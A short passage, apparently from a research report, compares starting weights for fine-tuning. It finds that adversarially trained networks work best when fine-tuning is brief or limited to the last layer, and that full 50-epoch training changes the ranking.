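The best starting weights depended on how much fine-tuning followed. With only five epochs, or with only the last layer trainable, the top three combinations all started from adversarially trained networks. When all layers were trained for 50 epochs, the best combination of this kind ranked ninth. The best total score after this full fine-tuning was 61% higher than after five epochs and 53% higher than with only the last layer trained. Someone who only has the compute for a short run on a small dataset would do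 best to start with an adversarially trained network, such as those Singh and colleagues have released.
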